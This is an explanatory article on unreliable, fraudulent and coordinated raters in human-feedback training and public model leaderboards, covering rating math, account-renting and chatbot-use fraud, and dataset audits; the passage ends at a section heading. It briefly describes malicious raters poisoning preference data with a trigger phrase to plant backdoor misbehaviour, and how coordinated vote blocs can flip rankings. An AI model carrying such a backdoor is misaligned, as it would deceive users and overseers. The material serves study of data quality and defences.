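# Unreliable and coordinated raters in human feedback for language models, and automated graders as a check on them

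## How human ratings train and rank language models, and how raters go wrong

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text. This alone does not make them answer questions helpfully, so developers add a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's responses and developers adjust the model towards the kind of response people preferred. Leaderboards also use such comparisons, in the form of votes from the public, to rank rival models. Both uses depend on raters, the people who compare or score model outputs, who may be paid contractors, volunteers or ordinary chatbot users.

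RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats it as one part of post-training, which also includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Models now supply much of the feedback that once came only from people, but developers still buy human ratings in bulk. In Lambert's example of a smaller contract, a vendor delivers about $500,000 worth of preference data in weekly batches, and the buyer expects to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones because of poor quality.

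### From a rater's screen to a trained model

A rater typically sees a prompt and two responses, and chooses one. The two responses and the record of the rater's choice make up a preference pair. In one pair from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic released, the prompt asks how to study for a test efficiently. The first response reads, in full, "That's a tough one." The second is a paragraph of ordinary advice about breaking the material into parts, reviewing it daily and resting. The rater chose the first response. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives this as an example of an incorrect preference.

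Some early interfaces let raters mark how strongly they preferred a response on an eight-step scale, but Lambert notes that developers then reduced the answer to a choice of one response over the other. The resulting data does not distinguish a hesitant preference from a firm one.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, from such records. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. To save time, each contractor ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt instead of comparing two. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs because it compares each response with every other. A contractor who ranks all nine without reading them therefore adds 36 worthless pairs to the data.

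The pairs then train a reward model, which gives any response a single number, its score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into a ranking. If A has score s_A and B has score s_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. If the scores are equal, A wins 50% of the time. If A's score is higher by 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 80%, so A wins four times for every win by B. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences.

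Training adjusts the reward model so that these probabilities fit the raters' choices. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. If the chosen response is ahead by 1.386, the penalty is only about 0.22. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the Anthropic data, and on average these scored the rater's choice, "That's a tough one", 5.86 below the study advice. At that gap the formula gives the rater's choice a probability of about 0.3%, and the penalty is about 5.86. Each pair's pull on the score difference equals one minus the predicted probability. The pull is 0.2 for the well-predicted pair and almost 1 for the mislabelled one, so a label that contradicts the rest of the data pulls about five times as hard as an ordinary correct one. The models still scored the study advice higher because so many other labels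 pulled the opposite way.

The last step doesn't involve raters. The language model responds to a new prompt, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm changes the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts for this, with no human labels. Because the score only approximates what raters want, too much optimisation yields responses that score well without being good, so the objective also penalises the model for drifting far from its starting point. The method gives a small group of people a lot of influence. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Training also passes on to the language model whatever the reward model has learned from bad ratings.

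### The same vote on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where anyone can type a prompt and get answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor votes for one answer, or presses "tie" or "both are bad", and only then learns which models wrote them. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports around 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users by January 2024, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports over three million votes in total. The organisers ask for comparisons rather than marks out of ten because they cannot make so many strangers grade by the same standard.

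Arena fits the Bradley-Terry formula to these votes, giving one score to each model, whereas a reward model gives one to each response. On the chess rating scale, where a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, a gap of 1.386 in Bradley-Terry scores is about 241 points.

Different voting patterns can produce the same fitted scores. Suppose A beats B in 80% of votes. Every rater might find A slightly better but vote somewhat inconsistently. Four in five raters might prefer A, while the fifth sincerely prefers B. Or 60% of the raters might read the answers and all prefer A, while the other 40% click at random, giving A half of their votes. The gap between the fitted scores is 1.386 in every case, so separating bad raters from honest ones requires more information than the scores.

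### Bad raters and honest disagreement

Raters who disagree are not necessarily rating badly. Another prompt in the Anthropic data asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program the user wants. The reward models of Wang and colleagues scored the two within 0.003 of each other, and careful raters could reasonably disagree about which is better. Even OpenAI's screened contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

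Honest raters also change their standards over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of fixed model versions. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it also rose within individual voters. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. The voters had become harder to please, probably because better models had come out, but their comparisons remained as useful as before. Comparing how often voters chose "both are bad" in 2024 with how often voters did in 2023 would therefore have cast suspicion on many honest people.

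An inattentive rater's answers depend little or not at all on the content. If the two responses swap places on the screen, an honest rater's vote follows the preferred response, however odd the preference, while an inattentive rater may keep pressing the left-hand button. Pay is one cause. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out that raters often earn a fixed sum per item and so gain by cutting corners.

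An unqualified rater reads the item and tries to judge it, but cannot. The survey cites an experiment in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. Whether a rater is qualified depends on the task, since a good judge of travel tips may be unable to assess a mathematical proof. An unqualified rater's error differs from honest disagreement because the question has a right answer that the rater cannot reach, so nobody is unqualified in this sense on a matter of taste.

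Fraudulent raters misrepresent who they are, what they know or where their work came from. Casper and colleagues noted in 2023 that people had begun to hand knowledge work to chatbots. When a rater does this, the buyer pays for a human judgment but receives a chatbot's, including its errors, and will later treat it as independent human evidence. This is a problem even though the answers may look excellent and the chatbot may be right more often than a tired contractor.

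Malicious raters deliberately give wrong labels to change how the model behaves. The survey's example is a rater who prefers the harmful response whenever a certain trigger phrase appears, so that the finished model misbehaves on that phrase and otherwise seems normal. According to the survey, it was unclear in 2023 how feasible this was. A person with unpopular tastes may cast equally unusual votes, but is reporting their real preferences.

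Coordinated raters follow a common plan, which need not be hostile. Contractors who share answers to finish a batch faster are also coordinating. Ten strangers who all dislike long responses will vote alike too, but their agreement is honest because each decides alone. The kinds of rater can overlap. For example, a person who runs five accounts and fills them all with chatbot output is both fraudulent and coordinated, and probably hasn't read the responses either.

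### Sybil accounts

Accounts that look like separate people but belong to one person or group are called "Sybils", a term from network security. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examined peer-to-peer systems, which guard against faulty or hostile computers by giving the same job to several machines. This fails if those machines are one machine under different names. Brian Zill, Douceur's colleague at Microsoft Research, suggested the term, after Flora Rheta Schreiber's 1973 book *Sybil*, about a woman treated for multiple personalities.

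Douceur proved that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, one attacker can always pose as many participants, except under assumptions that no large system meets. A system can require each identity to complete a resource-intensive task, such as solving a computational puzzle, but an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still present ten identities. If the tests do not all happen at the same time, the attacker can reuse the same resources for each new identity and create any number of them.

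An attack also needs fewer people than the number of accounts suggests. If a rating platform can withstand 10% bad accounts, and each cheater runs five, it can withstand only about 2% bad people. Arena's released vote log is a small example of the difficulty. Chen and colleagues explain that its voter identifier is derived from the network address, so one person who votes from several connections may appear as several voters. A company that hires contractors can ask for identity documents, which makes it the central authority in Douceur's sense, but this protects it only as well as its identity checks work.

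### Independent and coordinated error

Suppose again that model A wins 80% of honest votes against another model, but a fifth of all votes come from inattentive raters who click at random. A's share falls to 74%, and the fitted gap shrinks from 1.386 to about 1.05. The order is still right, and more votes make it more certain. Even if nine in ten votes were random, A would get 53% and still come out ahead with enough votes.

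If that fifth votes for B every time, A's share falls to 64%. Once such voters make up more than 37.5% of the total, B takes the lead, and collecting more votes from the same mixture makes the wrong order look better established. Far fewer are needed when the race is close; if A's true share is 52%, a bloc of about 4% is enough.

Buyers of training data face the same problem when they pay several raters to judge a pair of responses and take the majority answer. Suppose each rater picks the better response 70% of the time. The majority of eleven independent raters is right about 92% of the time. If one person controls all eleven accounts and gives the same answer on each, the majority is right only 70% of the time, even though the buyer has paid for eleven ratings.

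Random labels can be a worse problem than consistently wrong ones. In *Learning to love diligent trolls*, Ilagan (2023) simulated users who label a chatbot's utterances as safe or unsafe. Some were "lazy" trolls, who labelled at random, and others were "diligent" trolls, who gave the opposite of the right label. Comparing each user with the majority fails when most users are diligent trolls, because the honest users then look like the outliers. But the diligent trolls' labels are still informative, since they can be reversed once it is known that they are wrong. A statistical model of each user's tendencies recovered the right labels with high accuracy when 90% of the users were highly consistent diligent trolls, and did badly when the same share were lazy. The ratings alone could not show which users were honest, because they fit the model equally well with the honest users and diligent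 trolls swapped, so Ilagan had to assume that most of the utterances were safe.

Raters can also make the same errors without coordinating. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write responses that varied in assertiveness, and found that assertiveness skewed how many factual errors raters perceived. They also give preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive. Adding more raters with the same weakness would have made the mistaken ratings look better supported, as adding sybil accounts does.

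Automated graders are models that score or compare outputs in place of human raters or alongside them. Their proposed use is to provide evidence from outside the pool of human raters, cheaply enough to check or outweigh the bad ratings in it. Judging this proposal requires workers' accounts and surveys of the labelling industry, audits of released datasets, experiments with deliberately corrupted labels and manipulated votes, and tests of whether graders and humans make the same mistakes.

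## Reports and surveys from inside the labelling industry

Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, writes that large technology companies usually do not disclose which labelling firms they use, and that workers often have to sign agreements not to discuss the work elsewhere. What outsiders know about cheating therefore comes mostly from leaked documents, undercover reporting and workers who speak anonymously. This evidence can show that a kind of fraud exists, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many people commit it.

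### Why cheating pays

Casper and colleagues named payment per item as a reason to cut corners, and the gain can be large. If a comparison pays $5 and takes 20 minutes to do properly, a careful rater earns $15 an hour. One who clicks at random after two minutes earns $150, provided that the platform has enough tasks and pays before it checks them. That is $1,200 in an eight-hour day, as much as 80 hours of careful work, so the threat of losing the account is weak if the rater can easily get another one.

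The careful rater's wage in this example is realistic. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, who reported a median wage of $15 an hour. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid anything for waiting. At $15 an hour, a worker with 29 paid hours a week (the median) and eight unpaid hours averages about $11.76 an hour. In April 2026 Scale AI, one of the largest labelling firms, agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*.

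Time limits put pressure on honest raters too. Bianet interviewed a communications expert whose client sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for any that ran over. Under that rule, someone who spends fifteen minutes on a ten-minute task earns nothing, while someone who guesses within the limit gets the full fee. More than half of the American workers whose employers set an estimated time per task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. And 87% of all respondents said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for, so some of what a buyer takes for cheating is probably the work of unqualified raters. However, the union campaigns for these workers, and it asked them about their conditions but did not measure how accurate their ratings were.

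### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

Scale AI hires contractors through two platforms it owns, Remotasks and Outlier. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* recounts a 2025 report in the magazine *Inc.*, based on internal documents and interviews with former contractors, that cheating had overrun one of Scale's projects for Google. The project, "Bulba Experts", was supposed to use specialists to train Google's AI. Between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors filled it with "spam", the documents' term for material that included gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes".

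Former workers told *Inc.* that many of these contributors still got paid because too few people were available to track them down. One former queue manager, who reviewed and approved the work, said that nobody checked whether contributors had the degrees that clients required. The manager also recalled that the team that assigned contributors once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's group. Some whom Scale caught came back using a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location. "They had no authentication at the beginning," another former worker told the magazine, as quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025).

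Scale's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, said that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers".

This reply covers what Google received, not what contributors submitted, and the need for safeguards suggests that some of them did submit spam. The former workers' description of overwhelmed reviewers makes it hard to believe that Scale caught everything, but a queue manager may not see what is removed in later checks before the work leaves the company. Google may also have rejected bad batches, as the buyer in Lambert's example expects to do. Landymore wonders whether the spam explains the poor quality of Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, but offers no evidence of a connection.

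The figure of 800 spammers is also hard to use because it is one person's recollection and the share of the workforce it represents depends on the size of the project. It would be 80% of a workforce of 1,000 but 8% of a workforce of 10,000.

There is independent evidence that Scale's controls were loose. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* summarizes a Business Insider investigation of 85 documents that Scale had left open to anyone with the link. The documents included at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects, and outsiders could edit some of the files. Careless document sharing doesn't mean the ratings were wrong, but it makes the former workers' account of careless identity checks more plausible.

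Some of Scale's countermeasures were crude. Memos and guidelines told staff to refuse or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Such bans exclude honest raters as well as cheats, and give both a reason to work under someone else's name.

### The trade in rater accounts

Differences in pay between countries are another reason to do so. AFP reports that most data labellers live in low-wage countries, while pay is usually much higher in America and Europe. Dias puts the average in Brazil at less than $2 an hour. Because platforms such as Outlier set pay by the country where a worker is registered, an account in a rich country is valuable to someone in a poor one.

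AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes an undercover investigation of the market in worker accounts, which operates largely through Facebook and WhatsApp groups. Traders offered accounts at Outlier and other companies, including Prolific, which many academic researchers use. A worker can buy an account, or work on someone else's and split the wage with the owner. To appear to be in the right country, workers use residential proxies, which route their internet traffic through a home connection there. Platforms can recognise most commercial VPNs because their addresses are well known, but a residential proxy's address looks like that of an ordinary household.

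The reporters first posed as a resident of Spain. A man with a Kenyan phone number began to open an Outlier account in this person's name, and claimed that he got ten such accounts a day ready for work. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for a photo of an identity document, so they did not find out whether the account would have passed. Even a perfect document check would miss some rented accounts, because the owner may be a real person with a genuine passport who lets somebody else do the rating afterwards.

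Another trader offered the reporters an account for $70 and said it paid $35 an hour. Two hours of work would have covered the price, which might have been a warning. The reporters sent the $70, then another $30 when he asked for it. They gave up when he asked for $50 more, and they never got the account.

In a second experiment, the reporters posed as an account owner and offered 40% of the account's earnings to anyone who would do the work. On an account that pays $35 an hour, the worker would get $14 and the owner $21. The reporters spoke to six interested people in Kenya. One said he had recently worked on a Canadian account whose owner gave him half the earnings. Another, who called himself Mugo, said he managed a team of workers but that Outlier kept flagging his accounts as fraudulent and had "blocked my 40 accounts". He also claimed to be a project lead at Remotasks, which AlgorithmWatch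 considered unlikely because Remotasks had left Kenya, so his figure of 40 is also somewhat doubtful. If it is true, one operator obtained 40 accounts before Outlier caught them.

AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. Outlier didn't answer directly. It said in a statement that every contributor must pass identity verification before getting work. It also said that it monitors behaviour in real time for signs of fraud, and investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts. An American student in Germany who worked for Outlier told the reporters that the company had begun banning significantly more people.

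Business Insider looked at the same trade and found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts, according to passages quoted in Briefly's *AI training is booming*. Facebook's owner, Meta, then removed about 40 "groups and pieces of content". The labelling companies forbid reselling accounts and say they have safeguards against it, but internal documents showed that Scale had been fighting fraudulent and duplicate accounts for years.

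The number of groups is only loosely related to the number of raters working under false names. AlgorithmWatch found the same WhatsApp link under different profiles in different Facebook groups, so one trader can place many advertisements. Some traders also have no accounts to sell. But a single WhatsApp group had about 1,000 members, and two relatives who share an account would never need to advertise. AlgorithmWatch says in its subheading that criminal networks "are taking over" the management of accounts, but its evidence is a few conversations, and in the article it concludes only that traders and workers may belong to such networks.

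People who rent accounts do not necessarily give bad ratings. The man with the Canadian account said that accounts were suspended for poor work, and he claimed experience in mathematics, chemistry and biology. AlgorithmWatch suggests that so many of the workers were Kenyan because Remotasks had operated on a large scale in Kenya until it closed its business in March 2024. These workers may be experienced raters who lost their legal route to the work. They are fraudulent raters, but they could be more careful than the people whose names they use.

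The buyer is still misled. If a company wants to know which answers Italians prefer, and a man in Nairobi does the work using an Italian account, his ratings don't show what Italians prefer, however conscientious he is.

### Raters who hand the work to a chatbot

Raters with genuine accounts can also commit fraud by having a chatbot do their work. Scale's supervisors had this problem in the Google project and were advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect text from ChatGPT. Two years later it was still a problem on projects for OpenAI. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published on 22 September by the news site 404 Media, that labelling firms had dismissed several contractors for this reason. He spoke to three of the workers and obtained internal documents, one of which indicated that OpenAI's projects can include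 more than 10,000 contractors.

One of the three contractors admitted using AI, saying "I just needed a little boost", and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. One of the three said that colleagues used AI "all the time", and that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Two worked for Mercor, a firm that recruits experts to train AI. Mercor replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. OpenAI gave no detailed public reply, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, according to Bianet, so selective recruitment evidently doesn't keep this kind of fraud out.

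The instructions for people who check other contractors' work forbid them to use AI-text detectors such as GPTZero, because these "are not reliable". Reviewers must instead judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work, looking for signs such as repetitive wording, certain punctuation habits and very fast completion. They must not tell the contractor why they are suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide. Reviewers could therefore suspect honest contractors who work quickly and repeat themselves, and miss cheats who take their time. Even if the firms published the number of dismissals, it would be an uncertain guide to the number of cheats.

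Academic researchers also buy human judgments, and they have been more open about their difficulties. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, most of them in language technology and related fields, between August 2025 and March 2026. A hundred had used online crowds to collect free-text answers, often to evaluate model output. Of these, 44 had seen answers they believed were written by a language model.

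The 44 researchers mostly relied on indirect signs of AI use. Twenty-eight mentioned a style that resembled AI writing, and 28 mentioned unusually fast completion. Workers told only nine of them about using an AI tool. Twenty-five researchers excluded the suspect answers, while six kept them in the data without any special treatment, so AI-written answers can end up in a dataset even after its makers have noticed them.

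The 44% is the share of researchers who noticed at least one case of a crowd worker using AI, not the share of crowd workers who use it. If 1% of answers come from a chatbot, and each researcher collects 58 answers and spots every such case, about 44% of researchers will see at least one. The figure would be the same if 30% of answers came from a chatbot and researchers noticed only one case in thirty. The survey can't distinguish between these situations, although the second involves thirty times as much fraud.

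Researchers with more than five years of experience were more likely to have seen AI use (60% had). Velutharambath and colleagues take this as a sign that others had missed it. Researchers who have run more studies may also have had more chances to come across a case. The authors also acknowledge that people who already thought AI use was a problem were more likely to take part. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself, which the instructions did not forbid.

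Other studies have tried to estimate the rate among workers directly. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 30–40% of crowd workers relied on language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific said they used them to answer open-ended questions. The first figure is dated, because chatbots have since become far more capable and more widely used. The second depends on participants admitting to something that a researcher might refuse to pay for. Newer systems also allow a cruder fraud, in which an AI agent completes the whole survey by itself.

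These rates all concern written answers, so they do not carry over directly to preference pairs. A rater who only chooses between two responses leaves no prose for a reviewer to inspect, which makes it harder to detect a choice copied from a chatbot. But choosing is less work than writing, so raters may be less tempted to hand it over. How often paid raters use chatbots to compare responses is unknown. This matters especially for automated graders, because a rater who copies one language model may agree with a grader built on a similar model without adding any human evidence.

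### Sabotage, and the lack of a known conspiracy

Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies and wanted to damage them. This person said they either chose at random without paying attention or deliberately picked the worst response. International Business Times quotes them describing the job as "getting paid to make AI worse". They doubted that their ratings made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating responses.

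The doubt is reasonable if the errors are spread over a whole project. Suppose honest raters pick the better response 70% of the time, while the saboteur chooses at random on half of the pairs and picks the worse response on the rest, and so is right 25% of the time. If the saboteur is one of 300 raters who do equal amounts of work, the share of correct labels falls from 70% to 69.85%. The effect would be larger if the saboteur concentrated on a subject that few others rated, but nothing in the reported remarks suggests such a plan. The remarks also come from one anonymous person, and nobody has compared them with that person's actual ratings.

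None of these reports describes paid raters who worked together to steer a model towards a particular behaviour. The closest case is the operator who claimed to have 40 accounts, and he appears to have wanted the pay. Steering would have put that pay at risk, since labels that contradict everyone else's could get the accounts blocked. The incentive is different on a public leaderboard, where a model's developer can gain directly from extra votes.

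An operator of this kind might still sell the use of the accounts to somebody with other aims. The influence of 40 accounts would depend on the size of the project. Suppose a platform sends each item to three raters picked at random and keeps the majority answer. In a project with 10,000 raters, two or more of the 40 accounts would be assigned the same item only about once in 21,000 items. In a specialist project with 200 raters, this would happen on about one item in ten, and the accounts could decide the answer each time. A small project that needs rare expertise is therefore far more exposed than a large general one, and it also tends to have fewer people qualified to notice a problem.

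The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A careful group would produce labels that looked like honest disagreement, and a labelling firm that uncovered such a group would have little reason to tell the public or its other clients. But people committed the known frauds for simpler reasons, either to do less work for their pay or to get better-paid work than their own country offered.

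## Audits of released preference datasets

Labelling firms rarely share their records, but several companies and volunteer projects have published the ratings they collected. Researchers can search these datasets for signs of unreliable rating without relying on anyone's recollections. But the datasets often contain little beyond the prompts, the responses and the choices. Without a record of who made each choice, a researcher can't tell whether errors came from one careless rater or from occasional mistakes by many careful ones.

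### Agreement rates

The simplest measure of quality is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. In the 2022 paper that introduced the HH-RLHF dataset, Anthropic's researchers reported that they agreed with their crowd workers about 63% of the time. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Two raters choosing at random between two responses would agree 50% of the time, so both figures look poor.

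Careful raters also disagree. Suppose 70% of attentive people prefer response A and 30% prefer response B. Two of them chosen at random will both choose A 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both choose B 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). They therefore agree only 58% of the time, although neither has rated badly.

An agreement rate alone can't distinguish honest disagreement from random clicking. OpenAI's 72.6% could come from raters who honestly split about 84 to 16 on every pair, or from a workforce in which a third of the raters click at random and the rest all give the same answer. Anthropic's figure, which compares researchers with crowd workers, allows for even more random clicking. It could come from honest splits of about 75 to 25 in both groups, or from researchers who make no mistakes and crowd workers who click at random on 74% of the pairs. A high agreement rate doesn't show that raters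 are reliable either, because sybil accounts that all submit the same chatbot's choices agree 100% of the time.

Disagreement also depends on how the researcher asks the question. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students in computer science rate 720 preference pairs from HH-RLHF after an hour of training. Two students rated each pair, and each did so twice, at different times. In one task they chose the better response or said that neither was better. In the other they scored each response separately from 1 to 5.

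When the students chose directly, two of them gave the same answer 59% of the time. Random answers in the same proportions would have matched about 36% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev then compared each student's direct choice with the choice implied by that student's scores. These matched only 60% of the time, hardly more often than two students' direct choices did. The difference is clearer on weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises opposite choices more than near misses. It was 0.50 within students and 0.40 between them.

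Students strongly disagreed about 13% of the pairs in the first task and about 10% of the responses in the second, but only about a quarter of these disputed items overlapped. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous regardless of how the question is asked. When they discarded the strongly disputed pairs, agreement on the strength and direction of the students' choices (weighted kappa) rose from 0.43 to 0.72, and they describe the remaining data as high quality. But removing disagreements would raise agreement even if every rater had clicked at random.

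They repeated the exercise with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, very small by current standards, and counted the response whose text was more predictable to a model as the one it preferred. The models agreed with each other much more than the students did, with a weighted kappa above 0.8 in all but one pairing. The items that divided the models overlapped by less than 7% with those that divided the students. Disagreement between automated graders is therefore a poor guide to where people disagree, at least for models this small.

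### Raters who contradict themselves

Showing the same rater the same item twice is a better test because it removes the effect of differences in taste between people. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, applied this idea to two datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbots' responses on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues draw on a 1964 study of public opinion by Philip Converse, who found that people often gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Their paper uses "non-attitude" for an answer with no opinion behind it, and "constructed preference" for one formed on the spot from whatever stands out. Both differ from carelessness, since a person can read a question attentively and still have no settled view.

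An audit of PRISM found 136 cases, out of 683 candidates (20%), in which the same rater had scored near-identical items at least 15 points apart. But in 71 of these, the two responses were not identical, so the rater may have had a good reason to score them differently. Only 44 cases involved exactly the same prompt, response and model.

These 44 cases are the most convincing evidence in the study. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as confusion or inattention, and one as a real but unsettled opinion.

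This classification depends heavily on the researchers' judgment. They put all 18 cases of small talk among the non-attitudes because they could not imagine a real preference about a greeting. But a rater who clicks without reading would also give a greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100. The clearest signs of inattention came from broken responses, where the chatbot had only repeated the prompt. One rater scored one such response 1 and later 47, and probably didn't read it the second time.

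The study also reports much higher rates for PRISM. The median rater contradicted themselves on 56% of similar pairs, and an appendix gives an overall rate of 55% for about 44,000 pairs matched by prompt similarity. If the responses in those pairs often differed, as they did in half of the 136 cases, much of the apparent contradiction is ordinary judgment of different texts.

PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so the authors used seven pairs of similar prompts to check raters' consistency. A rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 comparisons (36%). This figure overstates inconsistency because the authors themselves considered one prompt more harmful than the other in four of the seven pairs. In one such pair, the first prompt asked how a school records grades and the second asked what personal details it keeps about its pupils. The 240 include 106 comparisons in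 which the rater's scores sensibly differed by more than 15 points in the direction the authors expected.

The three pairs the authors considered equivalent are a fairer test. Scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of these comparisons and more than 30 points in 17%. The most extreme rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the authors acknowledge that others might disagree.

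### What happens when the inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent PluriHarms raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by over 13 points. They did not identify these raters from the repeated prompts. Instead, they had three language models sort the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five rated prompts, they calculated

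inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores

A ratio well below 1 means that the rater scores prompts on one theme more alike than a random selection of prompts, and a ratio near 1 means that the theme makes no difference. The filter averages each rater's ratios and splits the raters at the median. It therefore removes about half of them, or roughly 50 people, although the paper's discussion refers to "removing only the most inconsistent annotators".

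They then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict, counting a score above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing from the less consistent half changed it on 11. It is unclear how these counts lead to the 18.6% figure. Seventeen is about 18.6% of 91 prompts, while the combined count of 28 is about 18.6% of 150. If the figure is based on 150 prompts, keeping only the more consistent half changes about 11% of verdicts. The paper also does not report the effect of removing a random half of the raters, which would show how many close verdicts change with any change of raters.

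The more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. With halves of equal size, removing the less consistent half raises the overall mean by half that difference, about 6.6 points.

The paper treats a high ratio as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A rater who gives five privacy prompts 90 each has no variance within the theme, while one who gives them 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, because they range from stalking to a routine question, has a lot. The filter could therefore remove people for making finer distinctions, including the one between grades and personal details that raters were expected to make.

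Most of the raters the filter removes are unlikely to be random clickers. One pair of equivalent prompts asked harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, and both prompts scored an average of 6.2. Raters who click at random would average 50. Even if everyone else had given these prompts zero, random clickers could make up only about 12% of the raters, whereas the filter removes half.

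Other findings in the study suggest that careless people are not the main cause. The ratios form a continuous spread with no cluster of bad raters. In a statistical model of the ratios, differences between raters account for only about 11% of the variance, while differences between themes account for about half. According to the study, inconsistencies also persist among raters who pass attention checks. The filter therefore seems to remove mainly attentive people who have unsettled views, draw finer distinctions or are more permissive. The flipped verdicts show that harm labels depend on which of these people a developer listens to, but they don't measure how much of the dataset comes from bad raters.

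A consistency check can also miss inattentive raters, since somebody who always clicks on 80 will pass any test based on repeated items. Still, repeats are a cheap way to catch random clicking, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend including them from the start. In their example, adding 500 repeats to a $5,000 task of 10,000 ratings costs another $250. They leave open whether filtering or weighting raters based on these checks improves the reward model.

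### Tired and distressed raters

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful or distressing work can shift raters' preferences for long periods. They suggest that raters under strain might favour replies that offer immediate and intense emotional validation. The paper includes an audit protocol and a plan for a pilot study, but no results.

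They worry that such a shift would not average out. Suppose raters choose an effusive reply over a plain one 40% of the time when rested and 70% of the time when strained. If half the labels come from each state, the effusive reply wins 55% of comparisons and the reward model learns to favour it, even if all the raters decide independently.

There is little evidence yet that this happens. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with much less on people who compare chatbot responses. They add that preference datasets usually lack information about raters' workload, breaks and earlier exposure to disturbing material. In their pilot, they would instead look for the effusive style in the output of publicly available models. Finding it there would be weak evidence, because a model can pick up that style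 from many sources. Showing raters the same pairs early and late in a shift would test the idea more directly.

### Estimates of noise by dataset

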